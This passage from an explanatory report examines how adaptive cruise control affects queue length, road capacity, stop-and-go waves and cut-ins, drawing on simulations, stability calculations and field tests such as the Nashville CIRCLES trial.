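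They took the figure of 138 cars per km for human drivers from published work rather than measuring it themselves. It is the lowest they found, so it gives the smallest difference from ACC that the published figures support. Earlier estimates implied even longer queues with ACC, with as few as 50 stopped cars per km, or 20 m of road each. But those estimates were extrapolated from measurements at higher speeds, and the researchers distrusted them enough to run new tests with cars that actually stopped.

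### When the queue reaches the next junction

Cars leave a queue at the rate the bottleneck allows, so a longer queue does not by itself delay them. The harm begins when the queue reaches a junction upstream. On a motorway, it can run back past an exit and trap drivers who would have left there. On city streets, it blocks cars heading elsewhere, which form their own queues, and those reach further junctions. The worst case is gridlock, where the blocked streets form a loop and nobody in it can move.

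A lane 170 m long holds 23 stopped cars when human drivers choose the spacing, 18 Corollas on the short gap setting and about 15 on the long one. To estimate the effect on a city, Lapardhaja and colleagues simulated a morning rush on two square grids of streets with traffic lights. One grid, loosely modelled on downtown Los Angeles, had 210 m between junctions. The other had 170 m, like midtown Manhattan. They took drivers' choice of gap setting from an older survey, in which half the drivers chose the short one.

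In a near-future scenario where half of all cars have ACC and half of those are electric, total travel time in the Los Angeles grid rose by 12%. The long-run result was far worse in the Manhattan grid.

| Cars in the Manhattan-like grid | Change in total travel time |
|---|---|
| 80% electric with ACC | +87% |
| 90% electric with ACC | +46% |
| All electric with ACC, short setting | +94% |
| All electric with ACC, extra-long setting | +14% |
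| 90% electric with ACC, adjusted to stop as close as human drivers | −39% |

Travel time rose most when every car used the short setting, even though cars on that setting could leave a queue at the highest rate. *Impacts of Adaptive Cruise Control on Urban Congestion* (Lapardhaja, 2023) defines capacity as the flow a road can sustain when no queue from downstream affects it. Once queues covered the grid, few streets met that condition, so the extra capacity went unused. The last row suggests a remedy, which is to keep ACC's higher flow but remove the long standstill gap. The researchers warn that stopping closer to the car ahead could lead to more rear-end collisions.

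They describe their assumptions as favourable to ACC, and most are. For example, traffic does not grow in future years, and no new cars enter after 80 minutes. But they assume that everyone who has ACC uses it all the time, even in a crawling queue on a city street. Schakel and colleagues recorded little ACC use in congestion, partly because drivers switched it off. If drivers switch ACC off before they join the queue, the queue will be as compact as today's. The forecasts also depend on using one petrol model and one electric model to represent every ACC car.

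### Slow restarts

Cars usually leave the front of a queue at a lower rate than the road carried before the queue formed. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009), put this "capacity drop" at 5 to 20%. Small delays are enough to cause it. If cars pass every 2 s, measured front bumper to front bumper, the flow is 1,800 cars an hour. Adding 0.2 s to each interval reduces it to about 1,640.

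ACC can add much more than that. In *Unlocking Potential Capacity Benefits of Electric Vehicles (EVs) with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lapardhaja, Yagantekin and colleagues cite tests in which, after a slowdown, a petrol car's front-to-front headway grew by about 1 s on the short setting, 1.3 s on medium and 1.6 s on long. The car responded late and then accelerated at only 0.5 to 1 m/s². For a Corolla on the short setting at 96 km/h, an extra second would cut the flow from about 2,670 cars an hour to 1,530.

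A car can make up the lost distance only by driving faster than its leader for a while, which requires a higher set speed. The Corolla caught up when its set speed was 8 km/h above the leader's, but then had to brake again. Yang, Chon-Kan Munoz and colleagues, who published a set of such field tests called MicroSimACC, caution that catching up takes a long time and that other traffic easily interrupts it. In their tests, ACC kept headways similar to those of human drivers in steady traffic, but reduced capacity where queues formed and speeds fluctuated.

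In the electric-car tests, the Ioniq 5 accelerated about twice as fast as the petrol car, and its average headway changed by less than 0.1 s on every setting. A Polestar 2 behaved similarly. A Tesla Model 3 had a powerful enough motor but accelerated gently and fell back as the petrol car had. The slow restart therefore depends on how the manufacturer programs the system as well as on the engine, and a software update could change it. The team drove the Polestar and the Tesla fewer times than the Ioniq.

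Schakel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about restarts. They found that headways were shorter with ACC than without it when cars were accelerating at more than 0.5 m/s² in saturated or congested traffic, which suggests that ACC empties a queue faster. Both findings can be true because Schakel and colleagues compared ACC with human drivers, who are also slow to follow when a queue starts to move, whereas the field tests compared ACC after a slowdown with the same system before it. Schakel and colleagues also left out speeds below 20 km/h, which excluded the first seconds after a stop, when a late response causes the most delay. The cases in AAA's test where ACC failed to resume at all would fall in those seconds too.

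Kesting and colleagues simulated an ACC system that restarts more briskly at the head of a jam. The outflow rose more than proportionally with the number of cars that had it. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, which reports similar simulations, offers the explanation that a quick car stuck behind a slow one cannot use its acceleration, so the benefit grows once more than about half of the cars are quick. These results show what a manufacturer could achieve, but some systems on sale, including those in the Corolla and the Tesla, were not built that way.

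### A simulation in which capacity rises

The Federal Highway Administration's 2026 comparison is more favourable to automation. Beigi, Li and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, took 59 automated, 59 small and 59 large vehicles from the TGSIM motorway recordings. To each they fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following:

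acceleration = a × [1 − (speed ÷ desired speed)^δ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, and δ determines how early the car eases off as it nears its desired speed. The desired gap follows the constant-time-gap rule, with extra distance added when the car is closing on the car ahead. A computer search tried different values until the simulated car's motion matched the filmed car's as closely as possible.

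| Fitted value | Small vehicles | Automated | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 1.462 s | 1.529 s | 1.871 s |
| Standstill gap | 3.62 m | 3.64 m | 3.54 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.45 m/s² | 1.50 m/s² | 1.44 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 1.65 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² | 1.30 m/s² |

In a queue of small cars, each 4.8 m long, moving at 5 m/s (18 km/h), a human-driven car and the gap ahead of it take up 4.8 + 3.62 + 1.462 × 5 = 15.7 m of lane. An automated car and its gap take up 4.8 + 3.64 + 1.529 × 5 = 16.1 m. A line of 200 cars is therefore 3.15 km long with human drivers and 3.22 km long with automation, a difference of 70 m. Automation also lowers the flow by 2%, from 1,144 to 1,119 cars an hour. If both lines stop, their lengths differ by only about 3 m.

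Yet Beigi and colleagues report that capacity in their simulations rose with the share of automated vehicles. The fitted gaps cannot explain this, because they are slightly longer for automated cars than for small human-driven ones. Slightly quicker acceleration and more uniform behaviour between vehicles may have helped. If the automated cars also replaced large vehicles in the simulated traffic, that alone would have shortened the average gap.

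TGSIM used only two or three test cars in each motorway recording, so the sample of 59 almost certainly includes repeated passes by the same cars.

### How the results can differ

The comparison also could not have found the long standstill gaps that the Berkeley team measured, because Beigi and colleagues limited their search to standstill gaps between 1 and 5 m. The Corollas stopped about 6 m behind the car ahead on the medium setting and about 7 m behind it on the long setting. Even with a wider search range, footage of traffic that kept moving would have provided little information about the standstill gap, which is a small part of the distance between moving cars.

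Models have for years given contradictory answers about how ACC affects road capacity. Lapardhaja, Doig Godier and colleagues cite one forecast in which capacity falls by 35% when every car uses ACC, and another in which it rises by more than 35%. They also point to a published model in which drivers who choose a longer following distance leave a queue faster, which makes no sense. *Inconsistency of AV Traffic Flow Impact*, a TRB conference session, reported that models nobody had checked against real vehicles tended to predict benefits, while field tests of commercial ACC showed losses of capacity and stability. Field tests measure real cars, but only in short lines, so the results still have to be extrapolated to a full road.

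The type of car also affects the gap. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared 269 pairs of cars in which an electric car followed on ACC with 57 in which a petrol car did. In cases matched for how the lead car drove, the electric cars kept shorter gaps and steadier speeds. A study of petrol cars on the long gap setting and a study of electric cars on the short one could therefore produce different capacity estimates that are both correct.

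Speed may explain more of the disagreement than anything else. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to more than 10 million four-second stretches of driving. With the fitted values, automated followers reduced the flow at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and increased it at 20 and 30 m/s. In simulations of a ring road, automation raised the maximum flow at the two higher speeds. But once the ring was congested, traffic of only automated vehicles had the lowest flow of any mix.

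Their "automated" vehicles range from ordinary cars using ACC to self-driving test vehicles. Some of the human driving data comes from other roads, so part of the difference may reflect where people drove. The pattern still fits the Berkeley measurements of slow traffic and the high capacities that Li, Chen and colleagues found on the shortest ACC setting. City streets in the rush hour mostly run at the low end of this speed range, so a capacity gain measured on a motorway is a poor guide to what would happen there.

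## Stop-and-go waves

The gap settings in the previous section apply to cars moving at a steady speed. Whether a queue rolls along or keeps stopping depends on whether each car overcorrects when the one ahead slows down. Gaps in this section are measured from bumper to bumper.

### How late braking grows

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h), each with a time gap of 1 s, and the first car slows to 7 m/s. At that speed, the second driver needs a gap of 7 m instead of 8 m. But this driver takes 2 s to slow down, and the gap shrinks by 2 m in that time, leaving it 1 m too short. To regain that metre, the driver has to go slower than the car ahead for a while, say at 6.5 m/s for 2 s.

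The third driver therefore sees the car ahead slow by 1.5 m/s. After the same 2 s delay, the gap is 3 m shorter, when it should be only 1.5 m shorter, so this driver slows to 5.75 m/s to recover the difference. Each driver slows one and a half times as much as the driver ahead, and the seventh car stops. If the drivers had kept time gaps of 2 s, each gap would have shrunk during the delay by exactly the amount the lower speed allowed, and nobody would have had to overcorrect.

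Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2008 that real drivers can produce a jam in this way on a road with no bottleneck and no lane changes. They put 22 cars on a 230 m circular track and asked the drivers to keep to 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics's announcement of the results. Each car had about 10.5 m of road, including its own length. The cars started evenly spaced, but small differences in speed grew until some stopped. Cars left the front of the stopped cluster at up to 40 km/h while others joined the back (*Shockwave traffic jam recreated for first time*, 2008). The even flow could last a while before it broke down, and *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam emerged after roughly 10 minutes.

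The same group then varied the number of cars on a larger circular track, 314 m around, inside a baseball stadium. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) found that traffic ran smoothly with 25 cars (12.6 m of road per car), while jams appeared with 28 or more (11.2 m or less per car). In one session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, as jams do on motorways.

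However, crowding alone did not produce waves. On the first day of the experiment the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not vary more as the track filled up, even with 40 cars on it. Tadaki and colleagues left most of that day out of their analysis, but it suggests that waves depend on how people follow the car ahead as well as on how many cars there are. A circular track also gives waves more opportunity to grow than a real road does, because a disturbance that reaches the last car carries on to the first.

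### When a disturbance grows

The linear control law from the previous section makes it possible to calculate whether an ACC car overcorrects. Suppose the speed of the car ahead varies as a sine wave around a constant value. The ACC car's speed settles into a sine wave with the same period, and the disturbance grows if this second wave has a larger amplitude than the first.

Let u be the leader's departure from the steady speed, v the follower's, and g the departure of the gap from its steady value. The standstill gap is constant, so it drops out. With gains k1 for the gap and k2 for the speed difference, and a time gap T:

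rate of change of g = u − v

rate of change of v = k1 × (g − T·v) + k2 × (u − v)

Differentiating the second equation and using the first to replace the rate of change of g gives an equation in the two speeds alone, where each prime stands for one differentiation:

v″ + (k1·T + k2)·v′ + k1·v = k1·u + k2·u′

For a sine wave of angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period, this leads to:

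(follower's swing ÷ leader's swing)² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) ÷ [(k1 − ω²)² + (k1·T + k2)²·ω²]

The disturbance does not grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Subtracting the top from the bottom leaves:

ω² × [ω² + k1 × (k1·T² + 2·k2·T − 2)]

This is nonnegative at every frequency if k1·T² + 2·k2·T is at least 2, and a line of such cars is then string stable. If the sum is below 2, disturbances that are slow enough (small ω) grow. The table compares two sets of gains at a time gap of 1.5 s.

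| | k1 = 0.05, k2 = 0.3 | k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| k1·T² | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 2·k2·T | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Sum | 1.01 (unstable) | 2.25 (stable) |
| Change in swing per car, 47 s period | +7.6% | −1.3% |
| A swing of 1 m/s after 20 cars | 4.4 m/s | 0.77 m/s |

A person riding in an unstable car may not notice the problem. With the weaker gains, the car amplifies only disturbances with periods longer than about 28 s. It reduces a wobble with a 10 s period to less than half its size, so it can seem to drive more smoothly than the car ahead. A 7.6% increase in a slow swing is hard to feel, but it compounds from one car to the next.

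Because the ratios multiply, a single car that halves a swing can undo the growth caused by nine cars that each add 7.6%. This suggests that a few well-designed cars could calm a whole queue, but the same multiplication can build the wave up again behind them.

Lengthening the time gap to about 2.7 s would make the weaker gains stable, but fewer cars would get through per hour. The stronger gains become unstable when the gap is shortened to 1 s, where the sum is only 1.4. With fixed gains, the shortest following-distance setting therefore lets the most cars through at steady speeds but also amplifies disturbances the most when speeds vary.

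### Response delay

An ACC system needs time to measure the car ahead, filter out noise and adjust its own speed. Suppose it acts on the gap and the leader's speed as they were τ seconds ago, though it knows its own speed immediately. Repeating the calculation for slow disturbances gives a stricter condition:

k1·T² + 2·k2·T must be at least 2 + 2τ × (k1·T + k2)

For the stable car in the table, k1·T + k2 is 0.9, so each 0.1 s of delay raises the required sum by 0.18. The car's sum of 2.25 is too low once the delay exceeds 0.14 s. With a delay of 0.5 s, the car would need a sum of 2.9.

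When the car ahead slows, the following car holds its old speed until it reacts, so the gap shrinks and it then has to brake harder. It also keeps braking for a moment after the car ahead starts to speed up again, which opens a gap that it later has to close.

Making the car respond more strongly only partly helps, because a strong response to old information overshoots. *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2015) gives the limit for an older model in which a driver reacts only to the speed difference. Traffic becomes unstable when the strength of the reaction (the gain) multiplied by the delay exceeds one half, so with a delay of 1 s, a gain of 0.6 is too strong. Designers can instead shorten the delay, lengthen the gap between cars, or have cars send each other their speeds by radio so that a follower learns of braking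 sooner.

### Tests of ACC systems on sale

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. The driver of a saloon car ahead changed its cruise control speed in steps, for example between 55 and 49 mph (89 and 79 km/h), while the test car followed on ACC. Satellite receivers recorded both cars over a total of more than 1,200 miles. The researchers searched for the gains, time gap, standstill gap and delay that best reproduced each car's motion.

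All seven systems were string-unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. The last column of the table uses the condition for zero delay, which already requires a sum of 2.

| Car and setting | k1 | k2 | Time gap | Delay | k1·T² + 2·k2·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size saloon, shortest | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.82 s | 0.95 s | 0.59 |
| Full-size saloon, longest | 0.012 | 0.167 | 2.05 s | 0.99 s | 0.74 |
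| Compact SUV, longest | 0.022 | 0.221 | 1.85 s | 0.94 s | 0.89 |
| Full-size SUV, shortest | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.55 s | 0.99 s | 0.30 |

These rows include the highest and lowest sums among the 14 combinations of car and setting. None of the sums came close to 2, so the cars would have been unstable even if they had responded instantly. Several fitted delays are just under 1 s, the longest the search allowed, so the true delays may be longer.

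To check the result on a real line of cars, Gunter and colleagues put seven identical saloons, with ACC on its shortest setting, behind a computer-controlled lead car. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked more than the one ahead, with the drop in speed growing by an average of about 23% per car. The last car slowed by 25 mph, and its ACC then switched off, returning speed control to the driver. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, with the last car staying above 30 mph and its ACC still on.

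The cars differed widely in how fast they amplified the same slowdown. In simulations with one of the SUVs on its shortest setting, ACC switched off in lines of more than four vehicles, but with a hybrid hatchback it stayed on in lines of up to 15. For most models, disturbances grew more slowly on the longest setting, as the condition predicts.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that the ACC on a 2015 luxury electric car was string-unstable but could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. That fits the calculation above, in which quick wobbles shrink while slow ones grow.

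The seven cars were tested only above 25 mph, because the systems in four of them did not work below that speed, so the tests provide little evidence about crawling queues. The cars are also now eight model years old. Geffen and colleagues found steadier speeds in electric cars, which suggests that some newer models may do better. But they studied pairs of cars, where it is much easier to miss a speed change growing by a few per cent from one car to the next than it is in a long line.

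### Human drivers in a line of 25 cars

String-unstable ACC makes traffic worse only if it amplifies disturbances more than human drivers do. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does. They compared recordings of 25 cars following one another on a suburban road in Hefei, China, with a simulation that kept the first car's recorded motion but replaced the 24 followers with ACC cars. The simulated cars all obeyed the delayed control law, with parameters from Gunter and colleagues.

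| Scenario | Mean speed, people / ACC | Standard deviation of speed, people / ACC | Time below 5 km/h, people / ACC | Extra fuel with ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 28 / 28 km/h | 5.9 / 31.4 km/h | 0.3% / 36% | +370% |
| Mild disturbance | 29 / 30 km/h | 11.6 / 35.1 km/h | 9% / 41% | +396% |
| Strong disturbance | 45 / 45 km/h | 26.8 / 47.3 km/h | 15% / 36% | +331% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 13 / 13 km/h | 7.2 / 18.5 km/h | 10% / 44% | +169% |

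Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how people vary their gaps. In a separate track experiment, 11 drivers made 109 runs behind a lead car that repeated the same speed changes. Above roughly 24 km/h, the longest gaps people kept grew faster with speed than a fixed time gap would require. A driver with room to spare can respond gently to a slowdown and pass less of it on to the cars behind. In recordings of 22 commercial ACC systems, gaps grew in proportion to speed, without this extra room.

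The explanation is plausible, but an earlier account of the Hefei experiment contradicts the claim that people damped the disturbances. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the experiment in January 2013, found that the variation in speed increased from the front of the line to the back. When the line moved slowly, the rear cars stopped and started. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) reports the same kind of growth in Chinese and American experiments, whether drivers were told to catch up or to drive normally.

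The 2026 paper uses one run, in which the lead car averaged 39 km/h, to illustrate human drivers damping speed oscillations. Its four scenarios also include human driving that the researchers describe as strongly amplifying them.

People seem to amplify disturbances differently from what the linear law predicts. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) reports that the variation in speed grew at a steady or slowing rate along the Hefei line, whereas standard models predicted that the growth would at first accelerate, like compound interest. A possible reason is that drivers do not hold a fixed gap. One driver's spacing ranged from 30 to 60 m at about 51 km/h in one run, but stayed within 25 m at 56 km/h in another.

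A more serious problem is that the simulated ACC cars appear to brake harder than ordinary cars can. The model caps commanded acceleration at 3 m/s², yet the root-mean-square acceleration, a kind of average that includes braking, was 6.2 m/s² in the stable scenario and 8.5 m/s² in the strong one. Zhou and colleagues explain that these values include hard braking. But if cars never speed up faster than 3 m/s² and finish a run at about the speed they started, an average of 6.2 m/s² requires some braking of at least 12 m/s². Ordinary cars on a dry road manage about 8 to 10 m/s². The fuel figures come from the same simulated motion, so they don't reliably estimate how much fuel real cars using ACC would burn.

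Comparing measured human drivers with modelled ACC cars can show that cars behaving like the model would amplify a particular disturbance, but not that real ACC cars would have done worse than the drivers in Hefei, because any error in the model compounds from car to car. An error of 5% per car becomes a factor of more than three after 24 cars. The error could go in either direction, since the fitted model of the saloon underestimated how much the real line of cars amplified disturbances. The model may also be less reliable at the simulated speeds, because the seven cars were all tested above 40 km/h, while the simulated cars averaged less than 30 km/h in three of the four scenarios.

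A fair comparison would put the same cars behind the same leader, once with the system on and once with people driving. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) describes such an experiment on a track in China, with six automated cars in lines of 7 to 20 vehicles. For the lines that mixed automated and ordinary cars, the researchers also made runs with people driving every car. However, the automated cars were research vehicles with programmable controls, and the straight was only 1.5 km long, which a car at 50 km/h covers in under two minutes. Gunter and colleagues had no comparison with human drivers, and they caution that commercial ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do.

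### One car that calms a ring road

A system designed to damp waves can do so much better than ordinary ACC. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a ring 260 m around (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). They let a wave form and then changed how one car controlled its speed. A trained driver steered that car throughout, so it was closer to ACC than to Level 2, although *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes it as Level 2.

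In the first experiment, the car used a program called FollowerStopper, which drives at a set speed close to the traffic's average as long as the gap is safe. It lets the gap grow when the car ahead accelerates, then lets it shrink when that car brakes, instead of braking too. If the car isn't closing on the one ahead, the program holds its set speed at gaps above 6 m, slows as the gap shrinks below that, and stops below 4.5 m. If the car is closing at 3 m/s, the program begins to slow it at 15 m.

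In the second experiment, a trained driver did the same job by hand, trying to hold the average speed that an observer had calculated. In the third, the car calculated the average from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares traffic when the wave was present with traffic during the best period of control.

| Controller | Standard deviation of speed | Fuel per 100 km | Braking events per car per km | Cars per hour |
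|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | 24.6 → 14.1 l | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | 21.8 → 17.0 l | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Own average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | 29.0 → 20.9 l | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

When control stopped in the first two experiments, the wave came back, which is good evidence that the controlled car had caused the improvement. The trained driver's results show that much of the benefit comes from driving style, which a person can adopt without automation.

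The best period overstates how well FollowerStopper works, because its success depended on the right set speed. At 6.5 m/s it weakened the wave without removing it, and slightly fewer cars per hour got round the ring. At 7.5 m/s the traffic was smoothest. At 8 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, had to brake, and started the wave again. The researchers could see the whole ring and adjust the speed, which a car in a real queue cannot do. The third controller worked without this outside adjustment, but the flow fell by 2.5%.

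Stern and colleagues also told the other drivers to focus on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the wave themselves. This instruction probably made the waves stronger. The ring also had only one lane, so no car could pass the controlled one.

### One hundred cars near Nashville

From 14 to 18 November 2022, several of the same researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, as part of a consortium called CIRCLES. They used 100 cars with modified cruise control. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* describes the fleet as 100 Nissan Rogues. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later and more detailed account, also lists Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s.

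A central computer estimated traffic speeds along the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A second program in the car combined the target with what the car's sensors detected nearby. This program could control acceleration directly in the Toyotas, but in the Nissans and Cadillacs it could only change the settings of the ordinary ACC.

The central computer received reports from the test cars every second, but its data on the road as a whole came from a commercial traffic service and were typically about three minutes old. A wave moving backwards at 20 km/h travels 1 km in that time, so the researchers tried to correct for the delay before calculating target speeds.

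In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed one of the 100 cars, a RAV4, through a wave in the morning rush on 16 November. They used 276 roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle. The car's program calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first would avoid a crash even if the car ahead braked to a stop as hard as it could. The second would move the car towards its target speed. The third would match the braking of the car ahead as gently as the gap allowed.

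The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 m ahead of the controlled car and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, over the 400 m behind it. The typical departure from the average speed (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance) fell by about 31%, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s. The wave passed through the whole stretch two lanes further left, in a lane with no controlled car.

The effect faded with distance. The table compares all traffic within a given distance behind the car with traffic in the 1,400 m ahead of it.

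| Distance behind the car | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

The paper's introduction says the car produced a 50% reduction over the 1.4 km behind it, but this table shows that the reduction had disappeared over that distance. The introduction seems to mix up the distances ahead of and behind the car. Waves growing again behind the controlled car would explain the pattern, though traffic 1 km back may also have differed for other reasons.

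This result comes from one car in one wave. The researchers compared traffic ahead of the car with traffic behind it, and could not observe the same traffic without the car. The automation also may not have done all of the driving. The program could engage only above 20 mph (32 km/h), and a close cut-in or strong braking could switch it off. When that happened in slow traffic, the driver followed the program's commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat who watched the commands on a computer.

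The effect of the whole fleet is harder to establish. The team expected controlled cars to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 ordinary vehicles. According to Lee and colleagues, the team could also use one day's data to choose the next day's controller. This suited an engineering trial, but it meant that the five mornings may not have been repeats of the same experiment. In an article for INFORMS (2023), an operations research society, a team member mentions an energy saving of more than 15%, but that figure comes from simulations.

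Field experiments continued in autumn 2025 and led to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026).

### Smoother traffic and hard braking

Reducing the speed difference between two cars can greatly reduce how hard the following driver has to brake. To avoid hitting a car moving at a steady speed, the driver behind has to decelerate by at least the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m behind one that has slowed to 2 m/s, has to brake at 2.1 m/s² or more. If the wave is weaker and the car ahead has slowed only to 6 m/s, 0.5 m/s² is enough. Halving the speed difference cuts the required braking to a quarter and doubles the time to collision from 1.9 to 3.8 s.

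By the same rule, the halved speed variance behind the RAV4 would mean about half as much braking in the same space, provided that the differences between neighbouring cars shrank along with the overall variance. This is an inference, because Hayat and colleagues measured speed variance, not braking. On the ring road, Stern and colleagues counted braking events, which fell by 74 to 99%. They set the threshold for an event separately in each experiment, based on the braking during the wave. The counts therefore show a large relative drop, but they cannot be compared with counts of braking above a fixed limit, such as the 4 m/s² that Varotto and colleagues used on Dutch roads.

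Commercial ACC that amplifies disturbances has the opposite effect, and the cars at the back brake hardest. In the line of saloons, the leader slowed by 6 mph and the last car by 25 mph. A driver without assistance who is following such a line has to deal with the larger slowdown, even though the leader barely braked.

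## Cut-ins and lane changes in dense traffic

The slowdowns in the previous section reached each car from the vehicle ahead. On a road with several lanes, a slowdown can also start when a driver in the next lane moves into the gap that an assisted car keeps in front of it. Gaps in this section are measured from bumper to bumper.

### How a cut-in unfolds

Drivers cut in when a gap in a neighbouring lane looks big enough. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models the probability of a cut-in as a function of the gap's length and the speed of the car ahead, fitted to data from Interstate 24. The paper uses this model to test cars that calm stop-and-go waves, because those cars open large gaps that other drivers may fill.

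The entering car often changes speed as it moves over. In recordings of ordinary driving, *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) found larger speed changes in cut-ins than in other lane changes, possibly because the driver has to work harder to fit in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) replays one case in front of a car from Waymo, which runs Level 4 robotaxis. The other car took 2.5 s to move over, and the gap in front of the Waymo car shrank from 12 m to 5 m. The other car was faster at first but braked as it entered, until the Waymo car was closing on it at 4.4 m/s, with a time to collision of 1.1 s. The paper rates this cut-in as only moderately severe.

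Until an ACC system recognises that the car cutting in is now the one to follow, it keeps following the old leader. If that leader is pulling away, the ACC car may accelerate towards the car that has just cut in. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with control settings fitted to commercial systems. The ACC car travelled at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the entering car braked for 2 s after moving in. The simulations varied how much slower the entering car was (up to 5 m/s) and how far it cut into the target gap (up to 5 m).

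Without a sensing delay, the simulated cars never collided. A delay of 0.3 s raised the probability of a collision to 10% on average and 80% in the worst case. The delay caused no collisions when the entering car was less than 2 m/s slower than the car behind it.

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a delay of 0.3 s shortens the gap by only 1.5 m. The simulated cars must therefore have had almost no room to spare in the harshest cases, and the percentages are a poor guide to crash rates on real roads. The results are more useful for showing that risk rose much faster with the difference in speed than with the missing distance. A cut-in from a lane moving at the same pace is therefore fairly harmless, while one from a stationary lane into a moving lane is dangerous even if the gap is long.

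When the simulated system anticipated a cut-in by 0.6 s, the average probability of a collision fell from 10% to 1%.

Once the system has recognised the new car, it brakes to restore its full gap. Under the simple control law from the section on gaps, with k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.5, a standstill gap of 3 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, the target gap at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is 18 m. If a car 4.5 m long moves in at the same speed and leaves 6 m behind it, the gap is 12 m too short. The system then initially brakes at 1.2 m/s², although the two cars are not getting closer. If the entering car were 2 m/s slower, the initial braking would be 2.2 m/s².

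In the milder case, the ACC car slows to about 8.6 m/s within 3 s and recovers half of the missing distance in a little over 5 s. The driver behind has to respond to a 1.4 m/s drop that nobody further ahead caused, and the drop grows if the cars behind amplify slowdowns. Once the ACC car has restored its 18 m gap, the space is as attractive to drivers changing lanes as it was before.

### Letting a short gap stand

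When a lane change leaves an abnormally short gap, human drivers usually accept it and ease back to a normal one rather than braking at once. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (2019) describes this behavior, which traffic engineers call relaxation. Standard car-following models leave it out, so their simulated drivers brake too hard when a car appears close in front.

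Relaxation typically takes 20 to 30 s, according to *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control to Reduce Lane-Change Disruptions* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). A driver in the example above could recover the missing 12 m over 25 s by travelling about 0.5 m/s slower than the new car. The slowdown for the cars behind would then be roughly a third of the one the ACC car caused.

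Zhou and colleagues propose building relaxation into ACC. They wrote a relaxation model for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from Comma.ai, and tested it on the road in a 2019 Honda Civic with its factory ACC hardware. In simulations, ACC with relaxation produced smaller speed changes after a cut-in, kept congestion from spreading to neighbouring lanes and let more traffic through after a bottleneck. The road test showed that the model can run on an existing car, but the benefits for traffic have so far appeared only in simulation.

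The drawback of relaxation is that the car spends longer close to the one ahead. If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, the follower must start braking within its time headway to avoid a collision. In the example, the ordinary ACC car gets back to a headway of 1 s after about 3 s, whereas the relaxing driver needs about 7 s. The slower recovery may be reasonable when the car that cut in is keeping pace with the traffic, but it is a bad choice when that car is slower or about to brake, so a relaxing ACC system would need to tell these cases apart.

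### Five cars in Los Angeles traffic

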